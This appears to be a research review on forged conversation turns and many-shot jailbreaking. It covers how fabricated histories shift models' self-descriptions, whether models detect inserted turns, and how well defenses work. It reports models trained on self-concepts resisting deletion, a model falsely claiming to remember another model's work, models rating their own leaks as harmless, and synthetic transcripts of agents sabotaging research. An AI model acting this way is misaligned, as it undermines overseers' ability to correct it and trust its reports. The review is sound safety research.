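Khadangi and colleagues examined how much a model's stories about its past build on its earlier answers. In their therapy sessions, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini described their training as a chaotic childhood, corrections as punishment and safety tests as betrayal, although no prompt had suggested these stories. To test whether the stories grew out of the conversation, the researchers ran 200 sessions, half with the full history and half with a fresh conversation for every question. Within each half, they varied the setting (therapy or an ordinary interview) and the interviewer's warmth. Coders who didn't know the condition counted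 recurring themes such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement.

Over whole sessions, the history made little difference. The standardized effect was 0.13 (0.2 usually counts as small), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.41. The first answer already contained many themes, 2.33 on average, before there was any history to build on. This average was the same in both conditions, as expected, because they are identical until the second question.

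The history did matter more as sessions went on. The number of themes rose by 0.044 per question with the full history and fell by 0.037 without it. Over ten questions, that adds up to a gap of about 0.8 themes, or a third of the starting level. By the eleventh question, ChatGPT and Grok were producing clearly more themes with the history than without it, while Gemini produced many either way. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that conversational history amplifies the stories but doesn't create them.

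This result limits what a forged-turn experiment on the same subject could show. If researchers inserted a forged turn about a punishing childhood and the model then described punishment, it might have produced much of that description anyway. They would need to insert a story that the model doesn't already tend to produce, or measure how much more often it describes punishment with the forged turn than without it.

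### Whether changed self-statements change behavior

A false self-description matters mainly to people who take it at face value, unless it has effects beyond the answer itself. The strongest evidence of such effects comes from training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on statements about what "I" refers to. In each run, a model learned one of five answers: its weights, the process currently running, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each answer defined what the model is and when it would cease to exist. The researchers removed everything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

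The models then faced scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of these things while leaving the others alone. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained versions did. The corresponding increases were 52 points for the running process, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal concerned something they had not been trained to identify with, the trained models were more willing than the untrained versions to approve it.

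Another scenario suggests that these choices reflect more than a general tendency toward self-preservation. A maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and hand its work to a substitute. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if the substitute was an identical copy and 18% of the time if it was an unrelated model. The untrained versions approved 47% of the time for the copy and 58% for the unrelated model. The trained models had apparently inferred that a copy would preserve what they had learned to call "I". In a different scenario, models designing a successor could make it either a continuation of themselves or a model that followed the operator. The untrained models chose a continuation 4% of the time, while models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so 43% to 48% of the time.

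The models chose between listed options in hypothetical scenarios and had no means to act on their choices. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. The main gap for forged turns is that the statements were trained into the models' weights, not placed in the prompt. Examples in a prompt can often produce the same kinds of change as light fine-tuning, so a few forged turns in which the assistant says "I am my weights" might shift the same choices. Running the same scenarios after such a history would test this with little effort.

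### Three readings of a changed self-description

Suppose a model that normally denies being narcissistic says "yes" after a fabricated history. There are at least three ways to understand the answer.

- **Playing a part.** The model is continuing as the character that the history sets up. Its usual self-description is still available and would return if the performance ended.
- **A changed internal estimate.** The history has shifted whatever the model uses internally to represent what kind of speaker it is, as in the belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues. Anything that depends on this estimate should then change too.
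- **A correct report of the record.** The model takes the question to be about the assistant in this conversation. That assistant has been boasting for a hundred turns, so "yes" is an accurate summary of a false record.

All three are consistent with the same "yes", but they predict different answers to further questions. In the tests below, the fabricated history stays in the model's context.

| Test | Playing a part | Changed estimate | Correct report |
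|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to drop any role, then repeat the question | Usual answer returns | Answer stays changed | Answer stays changed |
| Ask what it would answer in a new conversation with no history | Changed answer | Changed answer | Usual answer |
| Ask it to drop any role, then give it a task on which the trait would affect its choices | Usual choices | Changed choices | Usual choices |

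Each row singles out one reading, but the tests aren't perfect. A model told to drop a role might just start playing another, that of a candid model. More than one reading could also be partly true of the same answer.

Nobody appears to have run all three tests on a fabricated history, but some results are relevant. Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from Gemma's internal activity whether an answer was true or false. On questions about the topic of the replayed conversation, the probe's outputs reversed, so it classified false answers as true. The change therefore affected Gemma's internal activity as well as its choice of words. It was similar when Gemma wrote the assistant's replies itself.

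The researchers favor the role-playing interpretation, partly because of a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed the script, the probe's readings changed back and forth with the speaker. That is good evidence against a single settled estimate of what Gemma is, but not against an estimate of who is currently speaking, which would change in the same way.

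The effect of a history doesn't depend on its content alone. In another comparison, the researchers gave Gemma a history in which the user asks for a story and the assistant writes one about a language model, also called Gemma, that becomes conscious. This changed the probe's results much less than the conversation about consciousness did. Both texts carried the assistant tag, but only the conversation presented the claims as the assistant's own.

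Lampinen and colleagues came closest to running the first test in the table when they added an exchange to the end of the chakras script. In it, the user says the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the assistant criticizes its earlier replies. The probe's readings moved a long way back toward normal but didn't fully recover. If Gemma had only been performing, they should have recovered fully once the performance ended, so the result looks like a mixture of performance and something else. However, the researchers supplied the assistant's criticism as well as the user's request, so the exchange also gave Gemma new evidence about the speaker. A cleaner version would end with the user's request and let the model reply.

 

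In therapy sessions without forged turns, Khadangi and colleagues interrupted the models with one of three messages. In the first, they accurately summarized the conversation. In the second, they told the models that their emotional account was wrong and gave them a technical one instead. Neither message had a clear effect on the themes overall. In the third, they asked the models not to treat their earlier self-descriptions as memories and to answer afresh. This reduced the themes by 0.67 per answer, though session totals were not clearly lower. The third message resembles the new-conversation test, and the drop suggests that the models had been drawing partly on the record.

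Chen's study offers some support for the idea that a model accumulates an estimate from earlier turns, although it measured the model's stance toward the user, not its self-description. One set of system prompts led small open models to present themselves as the user's only support, and another led them to send the user to other people. After Chen replaced these prompts with a generic one but kept the history, the two groups stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. Shuffling the earlier turns made no difference. Removing the turns that had caused a shift reversed it, but waiting did not. The Bayesian account predicts that order won't matter when each turn adds separate evidence. The result fits less well with the idea that the model is performing a role, since the latest turns should then matter most.

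### The persona account and its critics

Marks and colleagues describe the assistant as one of many characters a model can write. On this account, the first two readings are nearly the same. If a model estimates which character is speaking and then writes that character's lines, a changed estimate and a new part are two descriptions of one process. The account may also explain why self-descriptions are so easy to change. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarize an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never coherently defined the assistant. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills in the missing parts with patterns from its training data, and could fill them in from forged turns too.

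Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide the best internal evidence for the account in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded each model's average internal activity in each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the default assistant's activity, which gave a direction that measures how much a model currently resembles the assistant. Steering a model away from the assistant along this direction changed the name, maker and past it claimed, all together. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally said it was Qwen, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

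Ordinary conversations also moved the models along this direction. Coding and writing tasks kept them near the assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. A history may therefore matter less than the question that follows it, at least in genuine conversations. Researchers could test whether this also holds for forged histories by measuring the position after 1, 10 and 100 forged turns, with the same final question each time.

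A model playing an assigned role may still be the assistant rather than a different character, which would explain how its usual self-description could return quickly. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal activity of a small Gemma model into thousands of features and compared the default assistant, assigned roles such as a janitor or a dog, and characters in a story. The assigned roles kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added others, but the story characters lacked this core. This fits the weak effect of stories in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is limited, because only a handful of the features brought out assistant-like behavior when the researchers amplified them.

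Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, raise a different objection. Marks and colleagues explain the broad misbehavior of models trained on insecure code as a shift toward a darker character. Costa and Vicente had such models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters, and found that the training had also damaged their ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before this training and 73% after it. The same amount of training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so fine-tuning itself caused part of the change. Each character's answers also varied more when the questions were repeated, and this increase was larger after training on insecure code than on secure code.

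Forged turns don't change the weights, so they can't cause lasting damage of this kind, but a long history might blur characters temporarily. The many-shot questionnaires can't show whether this happens. Their answers are consistent, fitting a trait almost 100% of the time, but a yes/no format can't reveal whether a model has stopped giving middle ratings. Repeating the questions on a graded scale, several times per history, would distinguish a model that has taken on a coherent new character from one that has only become more extreme.

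## Whether a model can tell that an earlier turn is not its own

A chat model has no memory of writing its earlier turns and can only read them. To tell that a turn is forged, it has to infer from the text that somebody else wrote it. The evidence may be a style that doesn't match the model's, content the model wouldn't produce, or a reply that is an unlikely answer to the question before it. The identical-transcript argument implies that no model can detect a forgery with none of these flaws.

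### How much models depend on the record

In psychology, choice blindness is the failure of people to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested it in people and in models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. On some trials, Wu then showed them the rejected response on a new page, told them they had chosen it, and asked why. They missed 91% of the swaps. They could no longer see the two responses side by side, so they had to rely on memory.

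Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses. After each comparison, the user calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. The model's real choice and its reasons were still in the conversation. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a second version, the model's first answer gave only its choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it, and one accepted it less often than before.

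Wu concludes that some models check such claims by shallow text matching and don't monitor themselves. But deference to the user may explain part of the result. DeepSeek-R1's bare choice was still in the conversation and plainly contradicted the user, so the model may have noticed the user's mistake and not corrected it. When the user stated the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the 13 models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

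In this experiment, the false claim came from the user, and no turns were forged, so the models could check the claim against a genuine turn. A forged turn is harder to detect because it replaces the record that the nine successful models relied on.

### The role tag as a default answer

Some models judge authorship by the role tag, the simplest clue in the record. Li and colleagues put the same text under different role tags and asked 25 open models who had written it. Seven models attributed the text to themselves when it had the assistant tag and rarely otherwise. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text had the assistant tag and at most 0.07 when it had any other tag. The text didn't have to be the model's own work, so these models would attribute a forged turn to themselves just as readily.

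The other 18 models didn't reliably claim assistant text as their own. In 12 of them, the researchers found no internal difference that separated the assistant's messages from those of the other two roles. The researchers edited the difference between roles in six of the seven models that did claim assistant text. When they gave an assistant message the internal values of a user message, the models claimed it at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages more often, though only slightly in some.

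A model that responds "I didn't write that" to a forged turn may have detected the forgery, or it may give the same response to turns it did write. Only a test that includes genuine turns can distinguish the two.

### Comparing a turn with what the model would have said

A model predicts what comes next at the start of every assistant turn, forged or real, so it can also check an earlier turn by comparing the recorded reply with the one it predicted. This is a little like remembering an intention, except that the model derives the intention from the same text.

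Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with one-word forged replies. The user gave Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, and Lindsey replaced Claude's reply with a random word. The user then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey next added the pattern of internal activity associated with the forged word while Claude Opus 4.1 was processing the sentence, before the word appeared. The model then disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the word did not have a similar effect, so the model must have been checking the word against something it had computed earlier. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. A random word is also about the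 easiest forgery to catch, since it has no connection with the sentence.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B, using prefills instead of complete turns. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with a few words about haggis. The model had to finish the answer and then report whether someone else had written the opening. For the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 56% to 99%.

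The researchers then changed the model's stored internal data after the answer was complete, replacing the data for "think of a food" with data from a question that asked about haggis directly. The probability of the correct verdict fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. Conversely, when Llama had chosen its own topic, replacing the stored data made it report a prefill that didn't exist, in all eight subjects tested. Its verdict evidently depended on whether the answer matched an intention stored with the question. These results explain how detection can work in one model, but they don't show how often it works.

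A model that detects a mismatch may not be able to identify its cause. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated a related experiment by Lindsey on large open models. They added concepts to the models' internal activity and asked whether the models noticed anything. The models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". If models detect forged turns in a similar way, their explanations of why a turn looks foreign may also be guesses.

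### Measuring detection and resistance separately

A model that breaks off after a forged turn about seizing power may have noticed the forgery, or it may just be refusing the content. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by using subjects with nothing at stake. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions, such as whether mountains are better than beaches, and asked each model every question in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences to be included.

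The researchers then tampered with the conversations in three ways. They inserted reasoning that broke off midway, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a forged turn followed by a user request for one final answer. Each kind had two versions, one against the model's preference and one for it. The second was a control, since it contained inserted text but no opinion that the model would reject.

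For resistance, GPT-5 judged whether the model's final answer departed from the side that the inserted text favored. For detection, a follow-up question asked the model whether all its earlier content was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. The researchers asked the same question after untampered conversations to count false alarms. They combined the two rates into one score:

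balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of tampered conversations disowned + share of untampered conversations claimed)

A model that always answers "me" scores 50%, as does one that guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68% when the inserted text opposed its preferences. It never disowned an untampered conversation, so these scores mean that it detected between 9% and 35% of the tampering. The lowest rate, 9%, was for complete forged turns.

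The next table divides the same trials by whether Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text and whether it resisted that text. Wang and colleagues report the two middle rows. The other two are approximations derived from the overall detection rates.

| Response of Claude Opus 4.5 | Tampered reasoning | Supplied opening | Forged turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disowned it and resisted | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| Disowned it but went along | 11% | 28% | 4% |
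| Resisted without disowning it | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Neither | 40% | 53% | 63% |

After a forged turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer about a third of the time, mostly while still accepting the forged turn as its own. In just over half of these cases, it gave its usual preference as if the earlier reply didn't exist. In others, it treated the forged answer as its own first attempt. For example, after a forged reply favoring open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and explained that its first answer had leaned toward what sounds good socially.

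When the opening of its reply was supplied, Opus 4.5 more often went along with text that it later disowned. One likely reason is that it had to continue an unfinished sentence, whereas after a forged turn it could begin a new reply to the user's next message.

The other models also show that detection and resistance are different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never detected tampering, yet sometimes resisted it. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

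Detection also depends heavily on how the model is asked. Opus 4.5's detection of forged turns that opposed its preferences rose from near chance to between 69% and 72% when it could reason before answering, or when the question explained how insertion works and what signs to look for. It stayed near chance when the question simply asked whether the model had written every word. A warning at the start of the conversation increased detection by 24 to 28 percentage points across the three kinds of tampering, but it also raised the rate at which the model departed from a genuine earlier answer from 1% to 12%.

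### Why style affects one and preference the other

Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument, so that they could compare the effect of another model's style with the effect of an opinion that the tested model rejects. The table gives these effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. If a model detects 10% of forgeries, its odds are 1 to 9, and an odds ratio of 4.7 would raise the rate to about 34%.

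| Model | Detection: foreign style | Detection: opposed preference | Resistance: foreign style | Resistance: opposed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In the three Claude models, style affected detection more than opinion did, while Gemini 3 Flash reacted to the opinion and not to the style. Opinion had the larger effect on resistance in all eight models. The figure of 1.6 for Opus 4.5 shrinks to almost nothing in the researchers' preferred analysis, which accounts for some questions being easier to resist on than others.

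The pattern makes sense because a model can judge who wrote a turn by comparing it with the way it writes, but to give a final answer about offices, it only has to think about offices again. A model that ignored its history and answered every question afresh would have perfect resistance and no detection. In line with this, Opus 4.5 resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, but it was no better at detecting the tampering on those questions.

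Resistance and detection diverged further when the researchers repeated the test with higher-stakes questions, which covered moral judgments and statements about matters such as seeking power. For tampered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. In one case, the forged turn argued, plainly out of character for the model, that it was wrong to wake a niece for school because she needed her sleep. Opus 4.5 answered that waking her was fine, but it still took responsibility for the forged argument, saying its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree."

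If models detect insertions mainly by their style, they should miss good imitations. When the researchers gave the model that wrote the insertions five genuine replies to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell to 6% for tampered reasoning and to zero for supplied openings and forged turns. When they rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of them and DeepSeek V3 none. Gemma 3 27B disowned only 1% of insertions in all capitals but 96% of those in internet baby talk. Some models that appear unable to detect tampering can therefore do so when the style is strange enough.

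The two measures aren't fully separate, because the model was asked about authorship after it gave its final answer. A model that had resisted a forged turn could see that its final answer conflicted with the forged one, which gave it a reason to be suspicious. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned a forged turn, 69% of its explanations mentioned the style and 50% mentioned such a contradiction. Resistance may therefore have caused some of the detection. Asking about authorship before the final answer would remove this problem.

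These explanations may also be unreliable. For tampered reasoning, 97% of them cited an odd format, mainly a visible label marking the text as private thinking. But the sample of untampered replies that Wang and colleagues print for this condition contains the same label, and Opus 4.5 did not disown untampered replies, so the label alone is very unlikely to have revealed the tampering.

### Longer and more realistic transcripts

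Models can disown earlier turns much more often in realistic settings. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to another computer. After continuing each transcript, Opus 4.5 was asked who had written the earlier turns, and it disowned them 88% of the time.

The 88% figure can't be read as a detection rate, because the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving this badly with which to measure false alarms. The model might have disowned genuine transcripts just as often because it doesn't regard itself as a model that sabotages research. Its balanced accuracy would then be 50%, no better than chance. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to catch the model in real misconduct and ask it the same question.

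Harmless transcripts do allow a control, and the results on them varied widely. The researchers collected software repairs, other agent tasks and ordinary chats from six models, then asked each model whether it had written them. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on software repairs and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. If models had a general ability to recognize their own work, the model that did better on repairs would probably also have done better on chats.

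Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had succeeded, though success had little to do with authorship. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 fix a bug and claimed the work, adding falsely, "I remember the whole thinking process." With the basic wording, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every repair, including most of its own successful ones.

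The other clue was a set of encoded labels that the testing software had accidentally attached to GPT-5.2's messages. The models could see the labels, but people viewing the transcripts couldn't. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it hadn't written a message. Leaving the labels in changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. On software repairs, the rate moved about 9 points in the opposite direction, a difference of only about four transcripts out of 47 in each condition.

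To compare models on equal terms, the researchers also took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. Fourteen models rated how likely it was that the turn had been inserted. Opus 4.6 did best, with ratings that would rank a replaced turn above an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o and two smaller GPT models scored below 50%, meaning they tended to rate the replacements as less suspicious than the originals.

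This test measures whether a model can tell that one turn came from a different source than its neighbors, which is narrower than recognizing its own turns. The conversations came from public datasets, so the tested model hadn't written the original turns either. A history in which a single forger wrote every assistant turn in a consistent style would have no such mismatch between turns.

Models that can spot an insertion when asked rarely mention it otherwise. When the user in these conversations asked for more help, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a person who denied the Holocaust, the researchers replaced a turn with an irrelevant answer about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked directly, but when asked to continue, it ignored the inserted turn and went on with the original subject.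 *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by four members of the team (Africa, Souly and colleagues), had described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

### Reactions to authorship that models don't report

A model can process a turn it didn't write differently from its own without saying so. G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain five models were about each next word as the models read answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion.

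They call this implicit recognition, but a model could behave differently after its own text without representing who wrote it. Its own replies consist of words it found likely, and a run of likely words makes it more confident about the next one. Whatever the cause, this reaction seems separate from the ability to report a prefill. In Llama, the internal signals for surprise and uncertainty did not contribute to the model's judgment of whether somebody had supplied the opening.

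Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient toward their own actions, which may be another reaction of this kind. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction if the change appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the leak in a new conversation, and at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

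Leniency also made the ratings less accurate, because it raised the ratings of bad work more than those of good work. When GPT-5 judged its own code in a new conversation, it rated a working solution above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in its previous turn. Claude Sonnet 4's figure for the same code was 99% in both positions.

Forged turns sometimes receive this leniency too. In a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, some models judged actions less risky when they appeared in an assistant turn, even though the model doing the rating had produced none of them. Nobody seems to have asked the same models both to rate such actions and to say who performed them. If a style unlike the model's own reduced the leniency even when the model said it had performed the action, its ratings would reflect a difference that it doesn't report.

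## Defenses, and the argument that no complete one exists

Developers can use training or warnings to make a model less responsive to a forged history, or they can protect the record from alteration before the model reads it. The power law helps show whether a defense of the first kind removes the effect of forged turns or only delays it.

### Raising the line or flattening it

On a log-log plot, some defenses raise the line, so that a harmful answer starts out less likely. Others flatten it, so that each further exchange adds less. In the invented example used earlier (C = 4, α = 0.3 and no floor), the typical probability of the harmful answer reaches 47% after 256 forged exchanges, where the negative log-likelihood is 0.76. The number of exchanges needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a value L is

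n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Doubling C multiplies this number by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Halving α squares the number. The last column of the table assumes 340 tokens per exchange, roughly the average in the longest prompts of the 2024 experiments.

| Defense | Probability after one exchange | Exchanges needed for 47% | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 256 | 87,000 |
| C doubled to 8 | 0.03% | about 2,580 | 880,000 |
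| α halved to 0.15 | 2% | 65,536 | 22 million |
| α reduced to 0 | 2% | never reached | none |

Doubling C makes the harmful answer about 55 times less likely after one exchange, but ten times as many exchanges cancel the gain, so a short test overstates the protection. A history of that length would fit in the 1-million-token window that Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list for Claude Fable 5.2. Halving α changes nothing after one exchange, but the same result would then take far too many exchanges to be practical. If α is zero, the history has no effect, but a model that gives the harmful answer 2% of the time will still do so.

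Raising the floor K would also work. With K = 4, the typical probability could never exceed 2%, however long the history.

Anil and colleagues accepted that a higher intercept might be enough for a deployed model with a limited context window. They doubted that this protection would last, because combining forged exchanges with other attacks can lower the intercept again, so they looked for defenses that reduce the slope or raise the floor.

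### Training against the attack

Ordinary safety training left the slope of the 2024 models unchanged, so Anil and colleagues trained models on the attack itself. They used supervised learning to fine-tune a model on harmless replies to forged histories of up to ten exchanges, then tested it on histories of up to 30. They also used reinforcement learning to penalize harmful replies to such histories from a smaller model in the Claude 2.0 family. Both methods raised the intercept, but neither changed the slope or the floor much. Devoting up to half of the reinforcement learning prompts to forged histories made no qualitative difference.

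Even the higher intercept may overstate the gain, since a model can become less likely to produce the fixed reference answers without becoming less likely to comply. Harmless reference answers also became less likely during reinforcement learning, which the team attributed to a change in the kind of reply the model gave. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's most likely words even more likely, but further experiments suggested that this was not the main reason for the higher intercept.

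The training histories were also short. A model trained to recover from ten forged exchanges may not have learned to recover from a hundred, and these results don't show what training on longer histories would do.

### Warnings and examples in the prompt

A developer can also add text to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues tested this against histories of 205 exchanges followed by a request for help with deception. Adding examples of refusals before the history cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while a written warning about jailbreaking both before and after the history cut it to 2%.

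The first of these changes is too small to mean much. In the team's main experiments, the undefended rate for the same kind of request and the same number of exchanges was 73%, so the baseline varied between experiments by more than the refusals changed the rate.

The Bayesian account offers an explanation for the difference. Refusals are more examples, and a modest number of them does little to offset 205 compliant replies. A warning suggests that the compliant replies may be an attempt to manipulate the model, which makes them weaker evidence about how the assistant behaves. A simpler explanation is that the model treats the warning as an instruction to refuse. Comparing the warning with an equally prominent instruction that doesn't mention manipulation could distinguish the two explanations.

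In a blog post accompanying the paper, Anil and colleagues described the method behind the 2% result as one of several that classify or modify a prompt before the model reads it, and reported that Anthropic had already put some mitigations in place. They also pointed out that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but would make the model less useful to everyone who needs long inputs.

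The team did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use. Wang and colleagues' results suggest one drawback, since a warning about inserted text also made Claude Opus 4.5 depart more often from its own genuine answers. If a developer imports a genuine transcript, a warned model could therefore depart from the answers in it. A classifier that looks for long runs of example exchanges could also block developers who use hundreds of examples for a legitimate task.

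### Training on recoveries

Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including forged histories in which the assistant insulted the user or helped with harmful requests. These histories had between 8 and 65 exchanges and ended with a reply in which the assistant broke the pattern and answered properly. The model learned only from that final reply. The training set also included ordinary conversations and some number puzzles to preserve the model's conversational ability and in-context learning.

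They combined this with input sanitization, in which the company hosting the model deletes real role tags from user input. They tested it on forged dialogues that used made-up speaker labels in place of the real tags.

The test histories had up to 48 exchanges. In the table, a negative slope means the harmful answer becomes more likely as the number of exchanges grows. Judging by the end points of the fitted lines, each slope is the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood when the number of exchanges doubles. The last two columns show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies appropriate after the longest histories with real tags.

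| Test set | Slope, untuned, tags removed | Slope, fine-tuned | Slope, fine-tuned, tags removed | Appropriate, untuned | Appropriate, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 | 79% | 96% |
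| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 | 4% | 100% |

With the real tags in place, the untuned model's slope on insults was also −0.013, and its slopes on the three sets of harmful requests were steeper than those in the first column. Fine-tuning therefore removed the downward slope on three of the four test sets. On the second set of harmful requests, it reversed the slope, so a longer history made the harmful answer less likely.

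Removing the tags raised the rate of appropriate replies to harmful requests to 99% or 100% without any fine-tuning, even though the slopes remained negative. Harmful answers had become so unlikely that 48 exchanges didn't make them likely. Removing the tags helped much less on insults, where the rate of appropriate replies rose to between 27% and 46%, depending on the judge.

The exception among the fine-tuned slopes is puzzling because it stayed clearly negative on harmful requests from the source used in training, where the defense should have worked best. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on this set at around 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens, about four times the 8,192-token context window they reported for the model. But Chen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with 256 harmful exchanges, so researchers could test the projection directly.

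#### Side effects

The researchers checked whether the training had damaged the model in other ways:

- **Refusing too much.** They gave both versions 200 requests that a model should refuse and 200 harmless ones that look dangerous. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused fewer of the harmless requests and was no worse at refusing the others.
- **Conversation.** On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, the average score went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which was not a statistically significant change. In direct comparisons of replies in longer ordinary conversations, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the untuned model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one 22%. The researchers attribute this to a change of style, with less explanation and fewer lists.
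- **In-context learning.** The models saw up to 64 examples in which a row of ones and zeros turned into a row of the words "even" and "odd", without any instructions. Both versions learned the rule equally well.

The last check matters most for the debate about defenses, but it covers only a narrow kind of learning. The training included number puzzles, which contain nothing suspicious. A harder test would use forged turns with a legitimate purpose, such as a game developer's sample dialogue for a rude shopkeeper. Training a model not to copy insults from its history might well make it worse at playing the shopkeeper.

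#### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning worked because half of the forged histories in training used made-up labels. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Their training histories were also up to six times as long as those in the 2024 study, which could matter just as much. An experiment that varied the labels and the length separately would show how much each contributed.

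They are less confident about removing tags. Llama 3.1 8B may have resisted the relabeled dialogues partly because it couldn't follow the unfamiliar labels, and they expect larger models to follow such labels more easily. The 2024 results support this concern, since changing the labels did not flatten the slope on Claude 2.0. Removing tags can also inconvenience an honest user who wants a summary of a raw chat log, because the log may lose the markers showing who was speaking.

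### Must a complete defense damage in-context learning?

The 2024 results suggested a pessimistic argument, which can be set out as follows.

1. Forged exchanges change a model's behavior through in-context learning, the same process that lets it learn from legitimate examples.
2. Any change that stops a model from learning from harmful examples also makes it worse at learning from harmless ones.
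3. A complete defense has to stop the model from learning from harmful examples, because otherwise a long enough history will succeed.
4. Therefore, a complete defense makes the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

Anil and colleagues put this more cautiously, warning that protecting a model without harming its in-context learning "may prove challenging". The stronger argument, that no complete defense exists, works only if each of its premises holds without exception.

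The first premise is plausible but incomplete. Harmful and harmless examples follow the same power law, which supports the premise, but many processes produce power laws. Very long contexts also seem to weaken safety behavior for other reasons. If they do, defense is no easier, because a defender has more than one process to deal with.

The third premise is true only if histories can be unlimited in length and the model is the only defense. Real context windows are finite. In the invented example, halving the slope would be enough, because the attack would then need 22 million tokens, more than any current model accepts. Software outside the model can also reject a forged history without changing how the model learns.

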